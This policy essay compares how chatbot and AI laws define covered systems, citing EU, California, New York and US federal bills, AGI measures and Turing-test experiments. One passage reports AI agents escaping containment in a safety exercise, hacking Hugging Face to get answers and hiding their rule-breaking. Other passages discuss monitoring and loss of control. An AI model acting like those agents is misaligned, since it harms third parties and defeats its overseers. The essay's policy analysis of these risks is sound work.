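The European Union's AI Act has the broadest definition. Its Article 50 applies from August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. The article's first paragraph requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one. The Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) sets four conditions: there must be an AI system, its provider must intend it to interact, the interaction must be direct, and it must be with natural persons. A single question and answer can count as interaction. The Commission lists companions, customer-support chatbots, coding agents and robotic pets as covered, but not spam filters, automated translation or ordinary factory robots.

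How human a system seems still matters in European law, through an exception to the disclosure duty. Providers don't have to tell people they are talking to an AI if that is already obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The more human a system seems, the harder it is to rely on this exception, which is sensible for a rule meant to prevent people from mistaking what they are talking to. The Commission doesn't treat the duty as a measure of overall danger. A system covered by it may also be high-risk or even illegal under other articles, and disclosure doesn't make an illegal system lawful.

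### Exemptions as a second trigger

Most of these laws cover a system only if it meets the definition and is used outside certain exempt settings. Tobey and colleagues found that every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots used for business purposes or other narrow functions, such as a limited feature of a video game. Like the combined conditions that Schuett recommends, these exemptions can reduce the number of low-risk systems a law covers, but they can't extend it to dangerous systems that the definition leaves out.

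How well an exemption works depends on what a company must show to qualify. California exempts a bot "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, technical assistance and a few similar purposes. Whether a bot qualifies depends partly on its users, since a student can confide in a programming helper even if its developer didn't intend that. New York's 2025 exemption for efficiency and research tools depends on how a company designs and markets its product, and marketing is easy to change. The 2026 law exempts such tools only if they are "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose".

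Someone outside the company could test that last condition, so it is harder to abuse, but it is also harder to meet. Many specialized chatbots run on general language models that can discuss almost anything, and their operators only instruct them to stay on topic. If a persistent user can get a programming assistant to talk about her loneliness, the assistant doesn't meet the condition, read literally. A court might accept a good-faith effort to keep the assistant on topic, but the text doesn't clearly allow for that.

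California's exemption for video games tracks the danger more closely. It covers bots that reply only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a dialogue on unrelated topics. A game character with a human face, voice and backstory could still qualify, because the exemption depends on what the bot can discuss. The exemption for smart speakers matters less, because it applies to stand-alone devices that neither sustain a relationship nor produce output likely to cause an emotional response, and few of those would be companion chatbots anyway. Both exemptions were controversial. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, SB 243 lost some support after amendments added them and replaced outside audits with self-reporting.

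Exempting a setting makes sense if people rarely become attached to software there. They probably rarely become attached to a bank's help line, but this is less certain for an assistant that employees talk to all day. Both New York laws nonetheless exempt systems that a business uses internally. Companies also have an interest in what is exempt, because they don't have to redesign exempt products. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to get states to write rules that exempt some key products.

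### Four systems under three definitions

The effect of a law's wording is easiest to see by comparing how different laws apply to the same four systems: a companion app that plays a devoted partner, a general assistant, a shop's customer-service bot, and a protein-design tool. The protein-design tool has no chat window; a scientist gives it a target shape, and it returns candidate sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins.

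| System | California SB 243 | New York's 2026 law | EU Article 50(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Covered: it gives humanlike responses and sustains a relationship | Covered: it converses and adapts its responses | Covered: it interacts directly with people |
| General assistant | Arguable: it can offer company, but the statute doesn't define "social needs" | Covered: it converses on any topic | Covered: it interacts directly with people |
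| Customer-service bot | Exempt if the shop uses it only for customer service | Exempt only if it can't respond on other topics | Covered, unless it is obviously AI |
| Protein-design tool | Not covered: it has no natural-language interface | Not covered, for the same reason | Probably not covered: it holds no conversation, and its users know it is software |

It is unclear whether the European duty covers the protein-design tool. The Commission counts a single exchange as interaction, which could bring the tool under the duty. But its examples of systems outside the duty include route planners that take one request and return one result, and the tool works in much the same way. The AI Act does not apply at all to systems that serve only scientific research.

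None of these answers depends on what the tool can design. If it can design a toxin, the hazard comes from the molecule, and only a test of the tool's abilities would reveal that. Suppose the developer adds a chat window so that scientists can describe the protein they want in plain English, but doesn't change what the tool can design. That natural-language interface would bring the tool under New York's law unless it can discuss only proteins, and a version sold for industrial use could come under Article 50. The tool would still fall outside SB 243 because it doesn't meet anyone's social needs.

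The same customer-service bot is exempt in California, covered in Europe and somewhere in between in New York. Covering it in Europe is easy to defend because the duty is light and a customer may well want to know whether a person is reading her complaint. In New York, a bot that can chat about the weather would lose its exemption, and the shop would have to keep all 12 features away from minors. That may change almost nothing for a bot that only tracks parcels, but it would be a bigger problem for one that remembers a customer's allergies from last month.

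### Duties about the appearance and duties about the harm

The main duty that addresses appearance is disclosing that a chatbot is not human, which all 12 state laws compared by Tobey and colleagues require. California requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human, so an app that calls itself an AI girlfriend on every screen might not have to give adult users any further notice. New York's 2025 law requires a notice even when no one would be misled, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours during a long one. Washington requires providers to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human to any user, while several other states require this only for minors.

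The European guidelines give the most detail on how to disclose that a system is artificial. A disclosure buried in the terms and conditions isn't enough by itself, and neither is calling the system an "assistant". An AI agent that negotiates or makes bookings must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. This information could help someone decide how far to trust the agent, but it wouldn't prevent the agent from breaking into a computer network. Trials are needed to find out whether repeated reminders protect users from becoming attached.

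Crisis protocols address harm directly. All 12 states require operators to detect when users express thoughts of suicide or self-harm and refer them to help. Oregon also requires further intervention, based on clinical best practice, if a user keeps expressing such thoughts after the referral. In China, providers must step in when a user's life is in danger and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft of China's rules had required a human to take over the conversation. Singer and Sheehan, citing the scholar Jeremy Daum, warned that this could make things worse for someone who thought the conversation was private.

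A crisis protocol can be useful even in a chatbot that doesn't seem human. If a teenager tells a homework helper that he wants to die, the program's reply matters a great deal, even if the program has no name or personality and has never asked about his feelings. Under New York's 2025 definition, its operator would have no duty to make sure it responds well. For this hazard, a narrow definition based on relationships leaves out cases that matter, and the broader wording in Colorado and the four similar states should leave out fewer.

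Limits for minors have grown the fastest. California's governor signed SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", on September 10, 2026. It keeps the definition from SB 243 but replaces its short list of duties toward minors. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a copy of the statute, sets out the new duties, most of which start in July 2027. By default, a child's chatbot will have no lasting memory, send no push notifications, and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Before launching a new chatbot, the operator must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The law also requires independent audits by 2029, but exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032.

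China goes further in one respect by banning virtual partners and virtual family members for all minors. It also requires a safety assessment before a service launches and another when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These thresholds are based on reach because a flaw in a popular service can hurt more people, and they apply regardless of how human the service seems.

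Connecticut adds a trigger based on capability. Tobey and colleagues report that a company may not offer a companion bot to minors if it could reasonably foresee that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. The definition covers anything that simulates human conversation, but whether minors may use a bot depends on what it can do. This comes close to a dangerous-capability evaluation, applied to emotional harm instead of weapons or hacking.

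Some duties concern both how human a system seems and the harm it can do. New York bans flattery and emotional appeals for minors, and SB 1119 requires reasonable measures against simulated romantic interest, excessive praise and requests for money to keep the relationship going. These are the kind of conduct rules Casey and Lemley recommend.

The two states enforce these rules differently. SB 1119 requires operators to take reasonable measures, so a company can point to its testing if something goes wrong. New York's definition of an unsafe feature covers what a system does "at any point" in an interaction, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $25,000. According to Brinsa, the Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether a single unexpected reply would be a violation. Language models' responses vary, so an operator could test carefully and still be unable to rule out such a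 reply.

### The dispute over breadth

The drafters wanted to stop companies from exploiting children's attachment. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored New York's bill, worked with the state attorney general and the advocacy group Common Sense Media. The New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill* describes a ban on many of the ways chatbots create emotional connections with minors. Gonzalez's memo on the bill, as Brinsa summarizes it, describes chatbots that act sad when young users leave them, to make the users feel guilty and stay longer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* that Hochul objected at the signing to companies selling children chatbots that were "pretending to be their friend or more".

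There is also a good reason to define the covered systems so broadly. Hochul cited a 16-year-old who died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT, a general assistant rather than a companion app. A law that covered only products sold as friends or partners might not have applied to ChatGPT.

Opponents worry that the law could limit access to useful products. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, told New York that the law could force companies to restrict tutoring, homework and programming tools. The Business Council of New York State opposed an earlier version in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that it would deprive minors of educational technology and that the state should first give the 2025 law time to work.

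The most convincing objection concerns memory. New York restricts a chatbot's use of personal or health information that a user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The Future of Privacy Forum imagines a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar with peanuts in it. The chatbot might not be allowed to use that information to warn her. Legislators listed memory as a danger in itself because it helps a chatbot simulate a friendship, but it also makes the chatbot more useful and, in this case, safer.

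ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, opposes bans on AI companions. It argues in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that many companions serve young people as tutors or coaches, and that most users don't confuse them with friends. This is a better argument against disclosure duties than against limits on emotional manipulation, since people can become attached to a program while knowing what it is. ITIF's concern about age checks is harder to answer, because an accurate check may require every adult to hand over an identity document, and teenagers can often get around less intrusive methods. New York's law requires operators to offer at least one method that either doesn't rely on government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and to delete the data afterwards.

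The federal GUARD Act, which ITIF criticizes, is unrelated to the robot bill of the same name. It would ban AI companions for minors and require all chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The original text, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), defines a companion as a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. This broad definition could include an AI tutor that tries to be encouraging. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* notes that civil liberties and privacy groups called the bill's language overly broad.

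An amendment from the Senate Judiciary Committee narrows the definition to chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, for example through persistent responses that suggest affection or attachment toward the user. The committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. The bill was reported to the full Senate on May 11 but has not become law. Other federal proposals on children's online safety are also advancing, but Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes a conflict between a Senate committee's versions and a House-passed package that several senators have called "toothless".

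A developer could easily avoid the amended definition by training its chatbot to stop expressing affection for users. If children become dependent mainly because the chatbot is always available and patient, the developer could keep offering it to minors and most of the danger would remain.

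## What rules cover when they compare AI with human ability

Most chatbot laws depend on how a system seems to its users. Rules that compare AI with human ability instead cover a system because it can do what people can do, regardless of how it seems. Such comparisons are much older than companion chatbots, since many definitions of AI refer to human thought.

### How policy documents define AI

Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, compared the definitions that AI researchers prefer with those in policy documents. They sorted both using a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which classifies definitions by whether they concern thinking or behavior and whether the standard is human or an ideal of rationality. A program that imitates a doctor's reasoning fits a definition based on human thinking, while one that finds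 the best diagnosis by methods no doctor would use fits a definition based on ideal behavior.

In 2019 Krafft and colleagues ran two surveys, with 98 and 86 researchers. Eighteen people in the first survey wrote their own definition of AI, and 72% of these definitions relied on an ideal standard. In the second, participants saw one example of each type of definition, and 65% chose one based on an ideal standard. Krafft and colleagues also examined 40 English-language policy documents from an inventory kept by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch. Fifteen of them made recommendations about AI without defining it. In the others, 57% of the definitions emphasized a comparison with human thought or behavior. A cruder check, a word search, found "human" in 28% of the researchers' definitions and 62% of those in the documents.

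Eighteen definitions are a very small sample, but the second survey supports the same conclusion. The documents are a less direct proxy for policy-makers, because companies and campaign groups wrote some of them. They are better evidence of what lawmakers read than of what they enact.

Krafft and colleagues worry that definitions comparing AI with humans fit hypothetical future machines and lead regulators to overlook systems already in use. Their examples are police tools. In the first survey, 80% of researchers classed automated license plate readers as AI, and 74% said the same of software that compares faces with booking photos. Earlier research had found that city government employees did not think of either as AI. If a city requires a review of all its AI systems, but its staff think AI means something like a mind, they might not review the face-matching software. Yet 83% of the researchers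 considered oppression and discrimination relevant to AI, about twice the share who said the same of threats to humanity's existence.

The study doesn't show that the wording of definitions causes this oversight, because nobody asked officials to apply different definitions to the same product. One of its human-based definitions, from the Alan Turing Institute, covers making computers do things that "require intelligence when done by humans", which arguably includes reading a license plate. The warning about hypothetical machines is also less relevant now, since an ordinary chatbot meets most of the human-based definitions that Krafft and colleagues collected. Their point about simple systems remains relevant, because face-matching software can send the police after the wrong person no matter how little it resembles a mind.

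They prefer the definition used by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. This definition clearly includes license plate readers, but it also includes a great deal of harmless software, so a law that used it would need another criterion to identify the dangerous systems.

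US federal law defines AI partly by its likeness to humans and partly by other criteria. Section 238(g) of the defense authorization act for 2019 lists five kinds of AI. One is a system "designed to think or act like a human ...". Another is a system that solves tasks requiring humanlike abilities such as perception, learning or communication. But the list also includes systems that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data, and systems designed to act rationally.

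A license plate reader trained on photographs therefore counts as AI whether or not anyone finds it humanlike. The definition's references to humans hardly narrow it. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers, loosely inspired by brain cells. The statute gives it as an example of a system designed to think or act like a human, even if the network only sorts spam.

The definition originally served to organize AI work at the Department of Defense. Congress chose wording close to the OECD's for the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, but the White House budget office returned to the section 238(g) definition in its April 2025 memorandum on how federal agencies use AI. Under that memorandum, agencies must take extra precautions only with "high-impact" AI, roughly where a system's output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety.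 The definition covers both the spam filter and the face-matching software, but whether the precautions apply depends on how each is used. Because of this second test, a clumsy comparison with humans in the definition does little harm.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The comparison with human ability matters far more if it alone can make a system illegal. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes proposals by lawmakers in the United States and Britain to ban superintelligent AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the American bill, which has not become law.

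*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September 2026, defines superintelligence by two alternative clauses. The first uses human ability as the standard, covering a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The other is a hazard test. It covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government, even if the system is bad at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry or applying tax law.

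In principle, the hazard test has no false alarms, because every system that meets it is dangerous by definition. But nobody can safely find out whether a system could overthrow a government by letting it try, so a regulator would have to infer the answer from lesser tests. A regulator can observe fairly directly whether a system matches people at a range of tasks, which is a good reason to include the comparison with human ability. However, that comparison would also cover any system that equals people at many things but couldn't disempower anyone.

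The text that the sponsors introduced on September 23 appears somewhat narrower. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, so one that only equals people would no longer qualify. "Most" is also harder to satisfy than "a broad range". A system that outperforms people at 40 of 100 kinds of task does so across a broad range, but not at most of them.

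The introduced text makes up for this with a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The definition, as quoted in the libertarian magazine Reason, covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and then lists six. The text would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one of them. The six include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

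Any one of these traits is enough to ban a system, and none requires comparing it with people in general, so that comparison would seldom determine whether a system is banned. A system that beat people at most cognitive tasks could almost certainly speed up AI research, so the ban would already cover it. Some of the traits may also cover harmless systems. A poker program deceives its opponents whenever it bluffs, so whether it would be legal depends on how narrowly the statute defines deception.

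Stan reports that a separate provision of the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules in place. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The bill combines a comparison with human ability, a hazard test, a list of dangerous capabilities and a compute threshold, but public debate has mostly been about the comparison with human ability.

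Sanders's main reason for the ban is loss of control. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), he argued that a system smarter than humans could act independently of them. He said it would be irresponsible to let companies build more advanced products if their leaders admit they are losing control, and he compared the possible damage to the Chernobyl disaster or a pandemic. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill.

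The sponsors also cited a break-in. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. The agents acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions, and they tried to hide it. This is strong evidence for rules about hacking and evading supervision, but much weaker evidence for a rule about matching human ability in general, because the break-in required only certain skills.

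Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. The sponsors' own press release stated that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the precursor list. Reason also objects that the bill would punish developers for what a system could do, before it has done any harm, with up to 20 years in prison for reckless as well as intentional violations.

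The comparison with human ability may also cover current products. Axios reported that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought it could qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, and the term means equaling people across most cognitive tasks, the first summary's "match or exceed" wording would have outlawed Astra.

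But covering existing systems is a false alarm only if those systems are harmless. If a model on the market can break into well-defended networks, a rule about network intrusion ought to cover it. The objection is stronger when applied to the penalty. A model that helps its developer's staff write code somewhat faster also accelerates AI research, and prison is a harsh punishment for misjudging whether it does so "greatly". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

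Casar has since moved toward a narrower rule. In November 2026 he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. This resembles Schuett's suggestion that laws target the abilities that might lead to general intelligence, though Reason notes that the September bill never defines the term.

An earlier bill, proposed by Senator Josh Hawley, also refers to AI that matches or exceeds human cognition in most domains, but it attaches a lighter consequence to the comparison. Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) gives the bill's stated purpose as having the Secretary of Energy establish an evaluation program. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. If a model were wrongly judged to match human cognition, its developer would have to cooperate with the program under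 this bill, but would lose the model under an outright ban.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

AI companies have also proposed comparisons with human ability. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. It used the comparison to argue that ordinary AI, far below that level, should not be held to the same standards.

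On November 30, 2026, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes their two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Brockman and Altman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan soon criticized this measure as missing much of what makes a model capable.

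Altman and Brockman suggested that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They did not propose a level for it, or explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Whether a model is more capable than people does not determine how hard it is to monitor. A model may be far better than any person at mathematics and still be easy to supervise, because a simple program can check its proofs. A less able model that runs as a thousand copies overnight may produce more work than its supervisors can read. A regulator that wants to preserve people's ability to monitor AI could test that ability directly, for instance by planting faults in a model's work and counting how many the human reviewers find.

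However, a law that refers to human ability as it stood in 2026 would eventually cover almost every new model, including cheap ones that society had learned to handle. Altman and Brockman's limits are relative to people, so they could rise with better defenses. But someone has to decide when the defenses are good enough, and companies that want to release a stronger model would have an interest in that decision.

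### Measuring human-level ability

A prosecutor or regulator would need some way to establish that a system has reached human level. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues offered one in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on many mental tests correlate.

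The resulting test has ten parts worth ten points each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100. GPT-5 (2025) scored a little under 60, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but none for storing long-term memories.

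This is much better than an undefined phrase like "human cognitive performance", because two people could apply it and get similar answers. It also specifies whose performance counts. The phrase in the Sanders and Casar bill could refer to an average adult, a trained professional or the best specialist in each field. A model might easily outperform the average adult in most domains while doing worse than the best specialist in nearly all of them.

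The equal weights are a choice, though, and nothing about danger justifies counting hearing as much as reasoning. The theory also describes how abilities cluster in people. Someone with a large vocabulary tends to do well on other mental tests too, so a psychologist can learn a lot from a short test. This kind of inference can fail badly for a machine. GPT-5's mathematics score, for example, would have been no guide to its memory.

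European law has a related problem with breadth. The AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, which it defines partly by "significant generality". The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has worked on assessing generality by how well a model performs across a range of cognitive abilities, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines use a simpler indicator. Under them, a model probably qualifies if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video.

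The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This test compares models with other AI rather than with humans. Such a rule keeps the strictest duties on the newest systems, but it may stop covering an older model once better ones appear, even if the older model is as dangerous as before.

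### When people are the right comparison

A serious argument for comparing AI with people is that society's defenses rely on the limits of human attackers. Skilled hackers are scarce, expect to be paid, need sleep and usually want to stay out of prison. A small company's network may be safe only because nobody capable of breaking into it has time to try. Once software can do the work of a skilled hacker, anyone with enough computers can run hundreds of copies, and that protection disappears. Human-level ability is therefore a meaningful threshold, since it is roughly the point where defenders can no longer rely on those limits.

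Supervision also depends on how an AI system's ability compares with people's. A manager can oversee a system only if she, or someone she trusts, can follow what it is doing. If the system is better at the task than any of them, they have to rely on its own explanations or on other software. This is why Altman and Brockman connect a limit on ability with monitoring.

A rule based on general ability could also cover hazards that more specific rules miss. Legislators can list only the hazards they have thought of, as Sanders and Casar did with their six traits. A system that can do most of what people can do might be able to do harmful things that nobody listed. It could also combine skills. An intruder may need to write code, impersonate an employee on the telephone and work out which stolen files are valuable, and a broadly capable system can try another route when one of these fails.

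The argument about defenses supports a narrower comparison than most of these proposals contain. The danger to a company's network depends on how the system compares with skilled hackers at hacking, not on how well it summarizes novels. Some dangerous-capability evaluations already make this comparison. It should also account for how much the system costs to run and how many copies can be run. A program slightly worse than a professional hacker may be more dangerous if it is a thousand times cheaper to run.

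### Systems with uneven ability

A general measure has to combine scores from different domains into one result, which is difficult when a system is far above people in some domains and far below them in others. Three hypothetical systems illustrate how much the result depends on the method of combining scores. In each domain, 100 is the level of a human expert. The capped average counts any higher score as 100, much as Hendrycks and colleagues give at most ten points for each ability.

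| | Intrusion specialist | All-rounder | Creative assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | 300 | 105 | 60 |
| Biology | 40 | 105 | 70 |
| Writing | 60 | 105 | 180 |
| Long-term memory | 20 | 105 | 150 |
| Vision | 30 | 105 | 140 |
| Average | 90 | 105 | 120 |
| Capped average | 50 | 100 | 86 |
| Domains above 100 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

A rule for systems that beat people in most domains would cover the all-rounder and the creative assistant but leave out the intrusion specialist, which is three times as good as an expert at breaking into networks. A rule based on the plain average would have the same flaw. A rule based on the capped average would leave out the creative assistant if the threshold were 100, but the capped average gives the specialist the lowest score of all, because ability beyond expert level doesn't raise the score. Only the all-rounder, which has expert-level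 ability in both intrusion and biology, fits the argument from breadth.

The result also depends on how the domains are divided. If the list split network intrusion into finding flaws, writing attack code, stealing passwords, moving between computers and avoiding detection, the specialist might beat people in five domains out of nine, and so in "most" domains, without having changed. A law that leaves the list open invites court disputes over these divisions. Fixing the list would let developers train systems to stay under the threshold. For example, a company could leave out long-term memory and sell a system that was just as good at breaking into networks.

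AlphaGo was far better than any human at one game, Go, and posed no danger. A rule based on general ability would rightly exclude it, but would also exclude a protein-design tool that was better than any biologist at designing toxins.

Whether a system's weaknesses make it safer depends on who would cause the harm. They offer little protection against deliberate misuse, because a criminal can supply what the system lacks. For example, he can make the phone calls himself and use a system that specializes in hacking to write the attack code. Weaknesses should matter more for loss of control. A system trying to act for months against its operator's wishes would need to plan, remember and avoid discovery by itself, and one serious gap might defeat it. A measure of general ability is therefore more useful for assessing this hazard than for assessing misuse.

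A low score may overstate the gap between AI and human ability, because a system can sometimes work around a weakness. For example, a model that can't form long-term memories can write notes in a file and read them the next day.

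## Experiments on what makes a system seem human

To find out how human a system seems, researchers have to ask people, whereas they can test its abilities without anyone's opinion. They usually use some version of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Some later writers took this as the pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) notes that it was a separate forecast. Recent experiments usually test whether judges do better than guessing.

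### The three-party test

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this test with modern language models in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, released in 2025 and published in a journal in May 2026. The players were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge had up to five minutes to question a person and an AI system side by side on a split screen.

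The software paired the players at random and drew each judge's AI opponents at random from four groups of systems, so the best judges were unlikely to all face the same model. Jones and Bergen also registered their hypotheses in advance, which kept them from changing the hypotheses to fit the results.

The researchers tested three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B) and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. The language models received instructions, called a prompt, before each conversation. The basic prompt explained the game, asked the model to convince the judge that it was human, and supplied some recent news. The persona prompt also asked the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

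A system's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked it as the human. Guessing would produce a win rate of 50%.

| System | Games | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 254 | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 247 | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 123 | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 141 | 28% | 42% | 36% |
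| ELIZA | 133 | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 125 | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona did significantly better than chance in both groups, meaning judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. LLaMa with the persona also beat chance among the Prolific judges, but its results among the students were consistent with guessing. A 50% win rate could also come from judges who weren't paying attention, but ELIZA scored well below 50% in both groups, so the judges were paying some attention.

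Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can be more convincing than a person because judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a model can fit their idea of a person better than a real stranger does. Jones and Bergen add that the human witnesses might have done as well as the model if someone had asked them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

Five minutes is short, so the researchers repeated the test with 15-minute conversations and 205 more people from Prolific. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. The longer conversations had nearly three times as many messages, but judges still couldn't reliably pick out the two language models.

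### What the persona changed

The persona prompt, which instructed GPT-4.5 to act like a shy teenager, doubled the model's win rate but didn't change its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. If the weights contain the knowledge needed to write attack code, they contain it with or without the persona.

Suppose a law covered any system that judges take for the human at least half the time. It would cover GPT-4.5 with the persona, but not after the developer deleted a few paragraphs of instructions. The law would cover LLaMa with the persona if the regulator recruited judges on Prolific, but not if the judges were students.

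GPT-4o and ELIZA would look about equally harmless under this law, although GPT-4o can write working software and ELIZA can only rearrange sentences. The comparison is a little unfair because GPT-4o wasn't given the persona in this experiment. In an earlier study where each judge talked to a single witness, GPT-4o with a persona passed as human 77% of the time. That format is easier for the machine, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but GPT-4o could clearly seem far more human than its 21% suggests, and a low score may only mean that a model wasn't given a persona.

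The experiment doesn't rule out that a persona affects what a model does. An earlier prompt by the same researchers described the character as bad at math and not very knowledgeable. A model that follows such instructions will probably do worse on a test of its abilities while it stays in character, so it would seem more human but less capable. Jones and Bergen did not test this directly by giving the models dangerous tasks with and without the persona. Whoever controls the prompt can still restore any lost ability by removing the persona.

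The persona matters a great deal for one hazard, impersonation. A swindler who wants a chatbot to pass as a lonely young woman needs it to seem human, and the prompt makes it better at that. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen mentions people who would like to use bots to obtain social security numbers. For this hazard, the win rate is a kind of dangerous-capability evaluation, and a much more direct one than a count of training operations.

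### How ELIZA worked, and why it still fools people

ELIZA replies by matching keywords and has no representation of what a conversation is about. It picks the highest-ranked keyword in the user's sentence. A rule attached to that keyword splits the sentence into pieces, and a template builds a reply from some of them, changing "my" to "your" and "I" to "you". If a user types "I am worried about my exams", the program can match "I am", keep the rest, and produce "How long have you been worried about your exams?" When it finds no keyword, it uses a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returns to an earlier remark.

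Jones and Bergen used Weizenbaum's best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, which imitates a psychotherapist. The role hides the program's lack of knowledge, since a therapist can respond to nearly anything with another question.

Jones and Bergen first measured ELIZA's success in a public online game. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they analyzed 4,730 games in which a judge talked to one witness for up to five minutes. ELIZA passed as human in 22% of its games, more often than the language model GPT-3.5 did with any of its prompts, and more often than several versions of the more advanced GPT-4. Real people passed only 66% of the time.

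Gullibility explains some of this, but many judges had reasons. ELIZA doesn't write long, helpful answers, and it rarely states a fact, so it rarely gets one wrong. Some judges thought it was too bad to be a modern AI. In the 2026 experiment, some chose it as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude. ELIZA's score therefore depends partly on what other chatbots are like, because once people expect AI to be polite and well informed, a program that is neither can seem more human.

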